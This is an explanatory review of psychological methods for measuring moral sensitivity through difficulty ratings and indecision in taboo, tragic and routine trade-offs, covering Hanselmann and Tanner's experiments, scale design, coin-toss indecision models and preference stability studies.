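# Measuring moral sensitivity through difficulty ratings and indecision in moral dilemmas

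## What moral sensitivity is and why difficulty might reveal it

Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. Psychologists treat it as a separate skill from working out what is right, since a person may reason well about a moral problem once it is pointed out but fail to notice it unprompted. In most tests, people read or watch a case and name the moral issues in it. A few experiments use a less direct method, in which researchers vary how many of two options carry a moral value and record how hard people find the choice.

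*Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) describes two managers of global companies that a human rights organisation has criticised for poor working conditions. One manager must choose between improving those conditions and building new production facilities that would make the company more competitive. The other must choose between improving conditions and dealing with the company's severe pollution. Hanselmann and Tanner expected the first manager's decision to be fairly easy, because competitiveness is not a moral value in the way that workers' safety is, and the second's to be hard, because there is a moral value on each side. Standard theories of rational choice treat the two problems alike, because each manager weighs a gain on one value against a loss on the other and takes the option with the greater overall worth. If Hanselmann and Tanner are right,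 the difficulty people report carries some information about what they have noticed.

### Noticing as a part of moral action

The American psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components. Moral sensitivity is awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the available responses. Moral judgement is working out which response is most justified. Moral motivation is putting that response ahead of other aims, and moral character is the persistence to carry it through. Rest and his colleagues later wrote that the components, though numbered, influence one another and occur in no set order.

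Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviewed the instruments for measuring the sensitivity component. She opens with the case of the Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s whose petrol tank could rupture in a rear-end collision at more than 30 miles an hour. A recall coordinator at Ford looked at the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that his concern for human well-being had faded during his time in the job. He might still have scored normally on a test of moral reasoning. Jordan notes that moral judgement, by far the most studied of the four components, explains only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour.

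Researchers disagree about what the noticing includes, and Jordan sorts their definitions into three groups. Rest held that no moral thought is wholly free of feeling, and tests in his tradition define sensitivity as recognizing an issue and responding to it emotionally. Later versions added empathy and reading other people's reactions. In the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, one of the oldest in this group, dental students observe a consultation, take over the dentist's role and say what they would recommend. Raters then judge how well the students picked up matters such as the patient's finances and competence to decide. A second group of definitions includes only recognition. Hebert and colleagues, for example, asked medical students to list every ethical issue they could find in a case. A third group combines recognition with importance, with researchers arguing that people filter out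 an issue they think trivial before it can affect the decision. Sparks and Hunt therefore had marketing researchers describe the issues in a case and then rate how much each one mattered.

Two weaknesses of these instruments help explain the appeal of a less direct test. First, asking respondents to list the ethical issues tells them that there are some, when part of the aim is to find out whether they would notice any. Some researchers avoided this problem. Clarkeburn, for example, gave science students a proposal to genetically modify animals and asked only what people should discuss before deciding on it. Second, free answers need raters to score them, and in three of the studies Jordan reviewed, the raters included the researchers themselves. Asking respondents how difficult a decision is gives them less of a hint that it involves ethical issues, and no one has to score their answers.

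Jordan also found that features of the situation were most consistently related to sensitivity. People notice more when the potential harm is greater, whereas findings on age and ethics teaching conflict across studies. This favours a design in which the experimenter varies the situation and measures whether responses change. Karcher had come close to this by giving accounting auditors some cases with a serious ethical problem, some with a mild one and some from which she had removed the problem.

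### Sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

To vary the moral content of a choice, an experimenter needs values that people treat differently from ordinary ones. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) described absolute values that people resist trading for other values, especially economic ones. They theorized that a protected value expresses a rule about actions rather than a wish for the best overall result. If so, a person who holds such a value should care little whether a violation is large or small, feel obliged to uphold the value herself, and respond to a demand for a trade-off with anger or with wishful thinking that no trade-off is necessary. Baron and Spranca found that these properties were associated with resistance to trade-offs, and Lim and Baron found the same properties in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States.

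Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call much the same thing a sacred value, but they define it by the community rather than the individual. A value is sacred if a moral community treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which makes even comparing it with something ordinary unacceptable. On this view, someone who puts a price on a friendship has already stopped being a friend. They add in a footnote that this describes what communities declare, and that people's actual choices may contradict it. Secular values are ordinary ones, such as money or convenience, that people trade without embarrassment.

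People often consider life, health, nature and justice sacred, but the list varies from person to person. Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists in the United States about buying and selling things such as body organs, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians showed almost no outrage. Socialists were also more offended than the other groups by ordinary purchases. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a value is sacred to every respondent. Hanselmann and Tanner had each respondent rate the value behind each option on a short questionnaire, the Sacred Values Measure. Below, "moral relevance" means the degree to which an option upholds a value that the respondent considers sacred.

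With two options and two kinds of value, three combinations are possible:

- A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, as when a manager must choose between workers' safety and production capacity.
- A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as with workers' safety and pollution.
- A routine trade-off involves two secular values. Hanselmann and Tanner's example is a choice between a job with a better salary and a job with a shorter journey to work.

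These labels depend on how the respondent understands the choice. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off will often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

### From sacred values to difficulty

In a taboo trade-off, such as one between workers' safety and extra production, a person who holds safety sacred does not need to estimate how much production would make up for an injury, because she thinks no amount would. Hanselmann and Tanner liken this to "one-reason decision making", a term used by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues for choosing on one sufficient reason and ignoring the rest.

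Earlier work gave some support for this step. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with strong protected values were unaffected by framing (changes of wording that leave the outcomes the same), while people with few such values showed robust framing effects. We would expect this if the value had already settled the choice. Hanselmann and Tanner also cite Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin's *What's Bad Is Easy* (2007), in which respondents found decisions about taboo values upsetting but easy, and said they needed little thought.

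Some choices set one sacred value against another. The manager who will not trade away safety or the environment has a budget that covers only one of them. The rule against trading away a sacred value, which made the taboo choice easy, now rules out both answers. No such rule applies in a routine trade-off. The job-seeker has to weigh salary against travelling time, which takes some effort and may leave some doubt.

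A sacred value can settle a choice only when one option upholds it and the other does not, as in a taboo trade-off. In a tragic trade-off both options uphold a sacred value, and in a routine one neither does, so the chooser needs some other basis for deciding. Taboo trade-offs should therefore be the easiest. Ranking the other two requires the further premise that sacrificing a sacred value is worse than giving up a secular one. In a tragic trade-off the chooser must make such a sacrifice whatever she does, so the predicted order from easiest to hardest is taboo, routine, tragic.

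A respondent's ratings could support one of the two premises and not the other. Someone who rated taboo choices as easy, and routine and tragic choices as equally hard, would be using sacred values to decide whenever they could settle the choice. But her ratings would not show that losing a sacred value troubled her more than a longer journey to work.

Difficulty should fall and then rise as the number of sacred values in a trade-off increases. Routine trade-offs, which involve none, should be harder than taboo trade-offs, which involve one, and tragic trade-offs, which involve two, should be hardest. Hanselmann and Tanner expected taboo choices to be easier than routine ones but more distressing, because the chooser realises that something important is at stake, although earlier work on consumer decisions had suggested that distress and difficulty rise together. The predicted dip in difficulty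 keeps respondents from passing the test merely by reacting to grave subject matter. Someone who called any choice about injuries or floods hard would rate taboo trade-offs as harder than routine ones and so get the order wrong.

A respondent who is blind to sacred values treats safety, output, clean rivers and salary all as goods with a price. He will find some choices closer than others, but how close a choice is should not vary regularly with the type of trade-off, so his difficulty ratings should not fall into the predicted order over a set of well-matched scenarios. This prediction depends heavily on the matching. One of Hanselmann and Tanner's taboo scenarios sets flood protection for a village against a facelift for the village square, and a person who thought only about repair bills might find that easy too.

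The test can also miss people who readily recognize moral issues. An official who sees that flood protection is a moral matter, but believes that any good can be traded for another, may weigh it against the village square at length and report a hard decision. He is morally sensitive by Jordan's definition, which requires only recognition, but he looks insensitive in this protocol because it detects only the response to values that a person refuses to trade. In that respect, the protocol is closer to the definitions that combine recognition with importance. From here on, "moral sensitivity" has this narrower meaning when it refers to a result of the protocol.

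People seem to expect others to show roughly the predicted pattern. Tetlock and colleagues had 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could pay for a liver transplant for a five-year-old, Johnny, or spend the million dollars on other hospital needs such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose between two desperately ill boys. Some participants read that Robert had decided quickly and easily, others that he had found the decision very difficult. On a seven-point scale, moral outrage at the taboo decision averaged 3.23 when he found it easy and 4.48 when he found it difficult. The pattern reversed for the tragic decision, with averages of 4.37 for easy and 3.18 for difficult. The study measured observers' reactions and did not directly test how hard the choice would feel to someone in Robert's position. But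 it shows that people approve or disapprove of how difficult someone finds a decision, which gives respondents who know what others expect a reason to report that level of difficulty.

### Difficulty, indecision and disagreement

Hanselmann and Tanner define decision difficulty as how hard or easy a person finds it to choose among the options. Difficulty is easy to confuse with indecision, where one person has no settled preference between the options, and with disagreement, where different people choose differently.

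Suppose Anna, a manager, agonises for a week over whether to spend the budget on safety or on pollution control, then backs safety without reservation. She found the decision difficult but is not undecided. Her colleague Ben backs pollution control at once and just as firmly, so they disagree although neither is in doubt. Clara would be content to toss a coin between the two projects. She is undecided, but she may not find the choice hard if she thinks either would do. An even split in a group's choices is therefore poor evidence that any member was undecided, because a board of people like Anna and Ben could also split evenly.

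People now ask AI language models moral questions. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) argue in *Crocodile Tears* that such a model should recognise a moral issue even when the user has not asked about one. They gave four models Hanselmann and Tanner's protocol as a baseline test because comparing answers to scenarios with and without sacred values can show whether a model responds to those values at all, without requiring the model to have feelings.

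## Writing the dilemmas and checking the moral relevance of each option

Researchers who treat difficulty as a sign of what people notice need choices that differ in how many sacred values they involve and in little else. Hanselmann and Tanner wrote a taboo and a tragic scenario about flood protection, another such pair about safety at work, and a routine scenario about a job offer.

In the flood scenarios of the first experiment, the respondent is president of the local authority in a village that has had a severe flood. Better flood protection would take up a considerable part of the annual budget. In the taboo version, the village would have to give up a facelift for its square, and in the tragic version, a project to train unemployed teenagers and help them into work. In the safety scenarios, the respondent runs a global company criticized for conditions in a Chinese factory. A large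 investment in safety would mean giving up a rise in profit (taboo) or laying off a third of the workforce (tragic). In the routine scenario, a parent who is the family's only earner has two job offers, one paying 80,000 Swiss francs a year with 20 days' holiday and the other 60,000 with 30 days.

Someone who read both flood scenarios could easily see that only the competing project had changed, so Hanselmann and Tanner arranged the scenarios in two combinations. One group received flood protection as the taboo scenario and safety at work as the tragic one, the other group received the reverse, and both received the job offer. If people find floods more troubling than factories, this should affect the taboo and tragic averages about equally. In the first experiment, 84 students at the University of Zurich answered all three scenarios in their combination, in random order. In the second, 130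 students each answered two of the three. *Taboo or tragic* (2008) describes a stricter separation, in which each participant saw only one type of trade-off. This prevents one scenario from influencing the answer to the next, but it requires comparing ratings from different people, who may use the same scale differently.

### The Sacred Values Measure

Respondents completed the Sacred Values Measure once for each option. In the first experiment it had four statements, which they rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

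- My stance on this issue might change over time.
- I would keep my opinion whatever the costs.
- I would find it hard to make concessions on this topic.
- The topic involves principles that we should defend in all circumstances.

For the second experiment they used an improved version with five statements. Respondents rated whether the option was about something:

- that we should not sacrifice for any benefit, financial or otherwise
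- that nobody can measure in money
- for which it is right to weigh costs against benefits
- that involves inviolable values
- on which they could be flexible if the situation required it.

Agreeing that one's stance might change, that cost-benefit analysis is right, or that one could be flexible counts against the value being sacred, so researchers have to reverse those answers before averaging.

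The measure's reliability rose from 0.66 to 0.81. These figures are Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the different statements are more closely correlated. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.7, so the four-statement version was a little weak. The change in wording probably matters more. Three of the four original statements are about how firmly someone holds an opinion, and a person can be stubborn about something she does not consider sacred. The later version has more to do with money and sacrifice, which is closer to what Tetlock and Baron meant by such values. Hanselmann and Tanner also report that in other studies, scores on the measure correlated above 0.76 with answers to questions about moral outrage, though the two remained statistically distinct.

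### A routine scenario that was only partly routine

The moral relevance ratings are a manipulation check: they test whether respondents saw the dilemmas as the experimenter intended. In a taboo trade-off, one option should score clearly higher than the other. In a tragic trade-off both should score high, and in a routine one both should score low.

In the first experiment, the taboo options averaged 4.85 and 3.11 and the tragic options 4.13 and 4.06, much as planned. The routine scenario matched the plan less closely. The higher salary averaged 3.03, but the longer holiday averaged 3.92, which was not significantly different from the 4.06 for the second option in the tragic scenarios. Hanselmann and Tanner concluded that the holiday option had touched on a sacred value. They do not say which, but a parent might well think of ten more days off as time with the children. The questionnaire's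 wording may also have contributed, since people can be unwilling to make concessions about holidays for ordinary reasons.

The job offer had become a mild taboo trade-off, with a gap of 0.89 between its options compared with 1.74 in the taboo scenarios. If a single sacred value makes a choice easier, respondents should have found this scenario easier than a truly routine one. That would have narrowed the difference in difficulty that Hanselmann and Tanner hoped to find between taboo and routine choices, so the flaw is unlikely to explain the difference they found.

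The second experiment replaced the longer holiday with a shorter journey to work. It also changed the safety scenarios so that the company had to choose between safety and extra production facilities (taboo) or between safety and environmental protection (tragic).

### Rating each option before the conflict appears

In the first experiment, respondents read about both options before rating either. A president who has just learned that flood protection would mean giving up the village's new square may already be choosing between them as she fills in the questionnaire. She may then rate flood protection as more sacred because she intends to choose it, so her rating would partly reflect the choice it is supposed to help explain.

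Hanselmann and Tanner dealt with this by telling the story in three steps. In the tragic safety scenario, the chief executive is at a management meeting where the first item is safety at work. She has to consider her position because there will be a vote at the end, and the respondent then completes the Sacred Values Measure for safety. The meeting turns to the company's waste and pollution, and the respondent completes the measure again for environmental protection. The chief executive learns only after this that the meeting has approved both projects and that the budget will not cover both. The order of the two options was random.

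The table gives the average rating of each option in both experiments.

| Trade-off and topic | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, flood | Flood protection 4.77; village square 3.14 | Flood protection 4.07; village square 2.82 |
| Taboo, safety | Safety 4.93; higher profit 3.09 | Safety 5.18; more production 2.33 |
| Tragic, flood | Flood protection 3.73; training for teenagers 4.11 | Flood protection 3.78; training for teenagers 4.32 |
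| Tragic, safety | Safety 4.53; preserving jobs 4.00 | Safety 5.49; environmental protection 5.41 |
| Routine, job offer | Higher salary 3.03; longer holiday 3.92 | Higher salary 2.77; shorter journey 2.46 |

The flood ratings suggest the concern was justified. In the first experiment, flood protection averaged 4.77 when the alternative was the village square and 3.73 when it was training for teenagers, although the flood was the same. In the second experiment, respondents rated flood protection before they knew of any conflict, and the difference fell from 1.04 to 0.29. This is not conclusive, because different people answered the two versions and the questionnaire had also changed.

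In the second set of ratings, pooled by dilemma type, the two options averaged 4.63 and 2.57 for taboo dilemmas, 4.63 and 4.86 for tragic ones, and 2.77 and 2.46 for routine ones. The small gap between the routine options was still statistically significant, but both averages were now well below the middle of the scale. The scenario, questionnaire and procedure all changed at once, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

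In both experiments, respondents completed the Sacred Values Measure before they rated how difficult the choice was. This order was still a problem, because questions about inviolable values reveal that the test is about ethics, which a difficulty rating alone would hardly do. If the questionnaire came last, respondents' choices could again influence how they answered it. A researcher could have a separate group rate the options, but would then not know which values the people making the choices held sacred.

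### Faults to look for in a set of dilemmas

The most serious weakness of the 2008 set is that it has only one routine scenario, which is also the only scenario about a job offer. The job offer concerns the respondent's own life, whereas in the other scenarios the respondent acts as an official or an executive and the consequences fall mainly on other people. If respondents find the job offer harder than the taboo scenarios, this might be because it involves no sacred value, or because people find it hard to choose between jobs. Recruiting more respondents would not show which explanation is right, since they would all be answering the same scenario.

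Difficulty ratings can vary widely even among similar dilemmas, so a single scenario can mislead. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) had 545 people in Germany rate 53 moral dilemmas, 38 drawn from historical events and 15 standard ones from psychology experiments. In the standard dilemmas, someone must usually decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, yet their average difficulty ranged from 2.80 to 5.39 on a seven-point scale. In the trolley dilemma, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can stop it by pushing a large stranger into its path. The trolley dilemma averaged 4.88 and the footbridge dilemma 3.41, although the numbers of deaths are identical. That difference of almost 1.5 points is more than twice the difference between taboo and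 routine choices in either of Hanselmann and Tanner's experiments. Körner and Deutsch complain that the field relies on a small and uniform stock of dilemmas, so results may reflect peculiarities of those dilemmas. This concern is greater when a category contains only one dilemma.

The "sacred" scores are also modest. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, flood protection averaged 4.07 in the taboo scenario of the second experiment. The standard deviation was 1.13, so most respondents probably scored between about 3 and 5, and few can have regarded flood protection as something never to be traded. The safety scenarios were much better, with averages above 5 for every option meant to be sacred. Hanselmann and Tanner compared difficulty according to the labels they had given the scenarios. If someone rated flood protection at 3 and the village square at 2,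 her answer counted as taboo even though she had in effect faced a routine choice. A researcher could instead sort the answers by each respondent's own ratings.

Differences in what is at stake are harder to remove. Even someone who thought only about repair bills might prefer flood protection to a new village square. In the first experiment, the average choice was 1.26 on a scale where 1 meant clearly in favour of flood protection. A helpful control would be an equally one-sided routine scenario, such as a choice between a job paying 80,000 francs and one paying 60,000 with one extra day of holiday. If people found that choice as easy as the taboo scenarios, the result could be explained without sacred values.

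The first safety scenarios were also unbalanced, because the company gave up a future gain in the taboo version but had to dismiss staff in the tragic one. People may find it harder to impose a loss than to forgo a gain, whatever values are involved. The second experiment was more balanced, because both projects had been approved and there was too little money for both. This design also avoided a confound that Körner and Deutsch criticise in the standard dilemmas, where respecting the moral rule always means doing nothing.

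Respondents may also struggle with a choice because they know too little about it. None of the scenarios gives the chance of another flood or the number of workers at risk. In Hanselmann and Tanner's abridged translations of their German texts, the second job offer has no figures for salary or distance, though the first gave exact salaries and holidays. Some respondents will supply their own figures, and others will look for a way out, such as borrowing money or spreading the work over two years. A vague budget encourages the wishful thinking that Baron and Spranca associated with protected values. When Körner and Deutsch selected historical events for their dilemmas, they left out any where another course of action seemed possible. They also had respondents rate how likely the stated consequences were and how plausible it was that there were no other options. Two questions like these could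 easily be added to the manipulation check.

### Other ways of varying a dilemma

Some researchers keep the story the same and change whether moral considerations conflict. In a congruent version, respect for a moral rule and concern for the consequences favour the same answer, and in an incongruent version they favour different answers. Lu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction*, used six such stories with 127 Chinese college students, 89 of whom scored high on a test of internet addiction. Killing one person to save five is incongruent, because the rule forbids it but the consequences favour it. Sacrificing one person for the health of another is congruent, because both considerations favour refusing. The students accepted or refused each action and then rated how difficult the judgement was from 1 to 5.

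The students found the incongruent versions harder. The difference was clearly significant and accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in ratings once the other effects in the analysis were set aside. Lu and colleagues do not report the average ratings, so we don't know how many scale points separated the versions. Students with high addiction scores found the dilemmas harder overall, but the effect of conflict did not differ significantly between the groups. In the three studies in Białek and De Neys's *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people solved dilemmas while also doing a demanding second task. Conflict again made the dilemmas feel harder, and it lowered people's confidence.

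This method keeps the topic the same, so it avoids the problem with the job offer. Someone who cared only about the rule should find both versions equally easy, and so should someone who cared only about consequences, provided the margin between benefits and costs is similar. If a person finds the incongruent version harder, she is probably responding to both the rule and the consequences. However, every version involves harming someone, so none is equivalent to a routine trade-off. The method can therefore show that conflict makes a choice harder, but not that a lone sacred value makes it easier, which is the more distinctive prediction of Hanselmann and Tanner's protocol.

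In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues looked at who gets hurt under each option. In the trolley dilemma, the person on the side track is safe unless the bystander acts. Their pregnancy dilemma has the same structure, since doctors can save either a woman or her unborn triplets. In their boat dilemma, by contrast, an overloaded boat will sink with four people on board unless the crew throws the heaviest into the sea. He dies either way, so counting only who lives and who dies, throwing him overboard is worse for nobody and better for the other three. Economists say that such an option Pareto-dominates the alternative. Neither option dominates in the trolley or pregnancy dilemma, and Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find these two equally hard and the boat dilemma easier.

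Sixty people saw the dilemmas in pairs, were told to aim at saving lives, and picked the harder decision in each pair. They split 30 to 30 between the trolley and pregnancy dilemmas. They picked the pregnancy dilemma over the boat dilemma by 38 to 22, and the trolley dilemma over the boat dilemma by 44 to 16. They also rated how much harder the chosen dilemma was on a slider from 0 to 100, and these ratings did not differ significantly between people who picked one dilemma in a pair and those who picked the other.

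The evidence is fairly weak. Kuhnert and colleagues report the 38–22 split as significant at the 5 per cent level, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052. The result for the trolley dilemma is much stronger. But the boat dilemma was the only one of its kind in the experiment, since they analysed a similar one about a hijacked aeroplane but did not test it. The boat dilemma might have seemed easier for reasons unrelated to its structure, the same problem as with the single job offer. They call for a replication with balanced materials and a larger sample.

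Even so, their distinction is useful for anyone writing tragic trade-offs. In Hanselmann and Tanner's first safety scenario, some of the workers who might lose their jobs could be the ones who would otherwise keep working in unsafe conditions. A respondent might conclude that an unsafe job is better for them than none, and then the two values conflict less sharply than they should in a tragic trade-off. The later choice between safety and pollution is less open to this reading.

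### An illustrative set within one topic

The following untested example shows how one topic could supply all three types of trade-off. The respondent is head of a secondary school whose governors have approved two building projects. Each costs £200,000, and the school has money for only one. The head has already tried to raise more, and the other project will have to wait at least ten years.

- Taboo: sprinklers that would make deaths in a fire in the science block less likely, or new stage lighting for the hall.
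- Tragic: the same sprinklers, or a lift to let pupils who use wheelchairs reach the laboratories, which are all upstairs and cannot move.
- Routine: the new stage lighting, or a larger common room for the oldest pupils.

The role, cost and delay are now the same in every version, and the head always decides for other people. The four projects form six pairs: one tragic, one routine and four taboo. Each project appears in two of the taboo pairs and in one of the other two pairs, so if people find the taboo pairs easier on average, it cannot be because those pairs contain different projects.

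A pilot group would first rate each project separately on the Sacred Values Measure. The sprinklers and the lift should score well above 4, and the lighting and common room well below it. If many people regarded the school play as sacred, researchers would have to drop the lighting. The pilot group should also rate how much they would like each project to happen, because the sprinklers may be more useful than the lighting. For that reason, the set also needs a one-sided routine pair, perhaps the stage lighting against a new sign for the gate.

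A set of dilemmas about one school covers only one topic, so a researcher could write parallel sets about, for example, a clinic and a public park. Each respondent would get a taboo choice from one set, a tragic choice from another and a routine choice from the third. If the topics were rotated across three groups of respondents, every topic would appear as each type of choice, and no respondent would see the same topic twice.

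## Choosing measures of difficulty and indecision

Once the dilemmas are ready, a researcher has to decide what to record about each choice. Hanselmann and Tanner made a prediction about difficulty, so they asked respondents to rate how difficult each choice was. Researchers who study indecision more often let people decline to choose, or ask them to make the same choice again on another day. These methods can give different results for the same person. Anna, who agonised for a week before backing safety, would score high on difficulty but not on indecision, while Clara, who would toss a coin, might do the reverse.

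### Ratings of difficulty

In Hanselmann and Tanner's first experiment, respondents made a choice and then rated how easy or difficult it had been to decide, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The question is short and clear, but a slip or a misreading can distort a single answer, and the researcher has no related answers to compare it with.

For the second experiment they used five items. Respondents rated the decision from very easy to very difficult and then rated how far they agreed that:

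- they would need more time to decide
- they would not ponder the decision for long
- they felt very ambivalent about it
- they felt certain which option to choose.

Researchers reverse the answers about pondering and certainty before averaging. Cronbach's alpha was 0.89.

The scale nevertheless mixes difficulty with indecision, because two of its items, ambivalence and uncertainty, are signs that a person has no settled preference. Suppose Anna fills it in at the end of her week. She gives 7 for difficulty and, after reversal, 7 for pondering, but only 1 each for needing more time, ambivalence and uncertainty, so her average is 3.4. Clara gives 1 each for difficulty, time and pondering, perhaps 4 for ambivalence, and 7 for uncertainty, so her average is 2.8. Their scores are close, even though Anna found the choice difficult but was not undecided, while Clara was undecided but did not find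 it difficult.

A high alpha does not rule this out. Most people who find a choice hard are probably also unsure about it, so their answers will be correlated even if difficulty and indecision are different. A tragic scenario may also raise all five answers, which would increase the correlation. The simplest remedy is to report the difficulty rating separately from the answers about ambivalence and certainty.

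The timing of the difficulty rating also matters. Respondents in the first experiment rated difficulty after recording their choice, and those in the second rated it before. People may feel surer of a decision once they have committed to it, so a later rating could understate how hard it was. An earlier rating could come from someone who has not finished thinking. Since both the items and the timing changed, a score of 3 does not mean the same thing in the two experiments, and only comparisons within an experiment are safe.

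### Why distress needs its own scale

Hanselmann and Tanner expected taboo choices to be upsetting but easy, so they had to measure distress separately from difficulty. A researcher who used distress as a measure of difficulty would conclude that taboo choices were hard, and one who averaged the two might find no difference.

Hanselmann and Tanner's first distress scale had five statements. Respondents rated how much they feared making the wrong choice, feared choosing at all, found the choice threatening, felt overwhelmed by it, and felt unmoved by it. This scale partly overlaps with difficulty, since a person who feels overwhelmed by a decision will probably also call it difficult. In the second experiment, they used the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a standard list of 20 words for feelings, and analysed the ten negative ones, such as "guilty", "upset" and "scared". These words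 have less to do with deciding, so they give a cleaner test of whether distress and difficulty are distinct. Hanselmann and Tanner warn that the two scales may not be comparable, because one mainly measures the stress of choosing and the other measures negative feelings in general.

### Midpoint answers

Respondents in both experiments gave their choice on a scale from 1 (clearly in favour of option 1) to 7 (clearly in favour of option 2). The scale records how strongly each person leans, which an either-or choice would not. Hanselmann and Tanner had no hypothesis about the choices and did not analyse them further, but the averages they report show how easily such a scale can mislead.

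Indecision is better measured by how close each person's answer is to 4, the midpoint of the scale, than by how close the group's average is. In the second experiment, the average choice between safety and environmental protection was 3.93, but the average cannot be used to tell how many respondents were undecided. The standard deviation was 2.07, so the group clearly disagreed. A standard deviation of about 2 would result if half the respondents had answered 2 and the other half 6, or if the answers had been spread evenly over the seven points. At most about half could have answered 4, and only if everyone else had chosen 1 or 7.

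Even a single answer of 4 is ambiguous. The respondent may be torn between the projects, not care which goes ahead, object to choosing between them, or hope to split the budget. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict, where a person thinks a great deal is morally at stake but sees no clear answer. The two call for different responses because an indifferent person will accept either outcome, while a conflicted person may regret both.

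What people say as they choose can help to separate them. *Internal Pluralism* examined interviews for back-and-forth reasoning, hedging, self-correction, discomfort with choosing and explicit statements of difficulty. A questionnaire could include an open question for anyone who answers 4, though raters would have to score the replies.

### Offering a coin toss

Researchers can also let respondents say that they would rather not decide. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people recruited online to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and participants read in the instructions that the patient who did not receive the kidney would probably die within a year. Some participants had to pick a patient, while others could also choose to "flip a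 coin".

In a first study with 15 pairs of patients, 62 people could use the coin and did so for 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. McElfresh and colleagues used these answers to test an assumption many researchers make, that people are undecided only when two options seem equally good to them. If so, people who would have used the coin should split evenly when they have to choose, so the researchers counted each coin toss as half a vote for each patient. The more popular patient in each pair then received 77 per cent of the votes, compared with 83 per cent among 60 people who had no coin. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated all answers as independent even though each person gave 15.

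If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would have tossed the coin favoured the more popular patient about 70 per cent of the time when they had to choose. Many of them apparently had a leaning but did not want to act on it. McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker if they have to choose, but most toss the coin if they can. A slight leaning can therefore look like a firm preference when people are forced to choose, and go undetected when they can toss a coin.

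### Five models of when people toss the coin

McElfresh and colleagues then turned five possible reasons for indecision into mathematical models. Each assumes that a person assigns an overall worth, or utility, to every patient. Write u(A) and u(B) for the utilities of patients A and B, and λ for a threshold that varies from person to person. Leaving random variation aside, the person tosses the coin in the following cases:

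- Min-δ: the patients are close in utility, so |u(A) − u(B)| ≤ λ.
- Max-δ: the patients are far apart in utility, so |u(A) − u(B)| ≥ λ.
- Min-U: neither patient seems a good enough candidate, so u(A) and u(B) are both at most λ.
- Max-U: both patients seem strong candidates, so u(A) and u(B) are both at least λ.
- Dom: neither patient is better on every feature by more than λ. If uₙ(A) is the utility of A's feature n, such as age, then A's smallest advantage over B is M(A,B), the minimum over n of uₙ(A) − uₙ(B). The person tosses the coin when M(A,B) and M(B,A) are both at most λ.

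With a threshold of zero, someone following the Dom rule would be undecided between a younger heavy drinker and an older light drinker, because each patient is better in one way. Someone following the Min-δ rule would weigh age against drinking and toss the coin only if the two patients' totals were close.

People do not apply such rules perfectly, so the models include random variation. Under Min-δ, let d = u(A) − u(B). The probability of tossing the coin is then

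exp(λ) / [exp(λ) + exp(d) + exp(−d)].

The three terms in the denominator correspond to tossing the coin, choosing A and choosing B. If λ is 1 and the patients have equal utility, the person tosses the coin 58 per cent of the time. If A's utility is higher by 3, she tosses the coin 12 per cent of the time and chooses A 88 per cent of the time.

To compare the models, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people 40 random pairs each, with the coin available. They set aside 26 who never used it. For each of the remaining 106, they fitted the models to half the answers and tested them on the other half. They assumed that a patient's utility was a weighted sum of the three features, and they also fitted a small neural network as a benchmark.

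No model fitted everyone. The neural network predicted best for 30 people, Min-δ for 29, Max-U for 22, Max-δ for 11, Min-U for 8 and Dom for none. The neural network did very badly for some people, probably because 20 answers are too few to train it. Among the five rules, Min-δ, the near-equality rule, was most often the best, but the other four together were best for more people.

We should treat the ranking with some caution. Min-δ typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 43 per cent and Max-U 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a random guess among three responses. With margins this small and so few answers per person, we cannot say with confidence which rule any individual followed. The score that McElfresh and colleagues print for Max-U also does not produce the rule they describe, so its success is harder to interpret.

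Max-U would still be worth testing in tragic trade-offs, because both options uphold something the respondent values highly. Min-δ predicts that people will use the coin in any close choice, including a routine one between two jobs, while Max-U predicts that they will use it more when they value both options highly. The kidney task cannot separate these predictions because every pair has a life at stake on both sides. Researchers could test them by adding a coin to Hanselmann and Tanner's scenarios, but they should not expect language models to use it as people do, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models rarely choose it.

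### Asking the same question again

A person without a settled preference may choose one option today and the other tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by inviting people to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between kidney patients, six of which appeared in every session. They chose three of the repeated pairs expecting near-unanimous answers and the other three expecting disagreement. They swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognize.

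They measured stability as the percentage of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated pair of patients. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people analysed, stability was above 99 per cent for the uncontroversial pairs and between 86 and 88 per cent for the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated pair. In the smaller study, with 19 people, stability was between 90 and 95 per cent for the controversial pairs.

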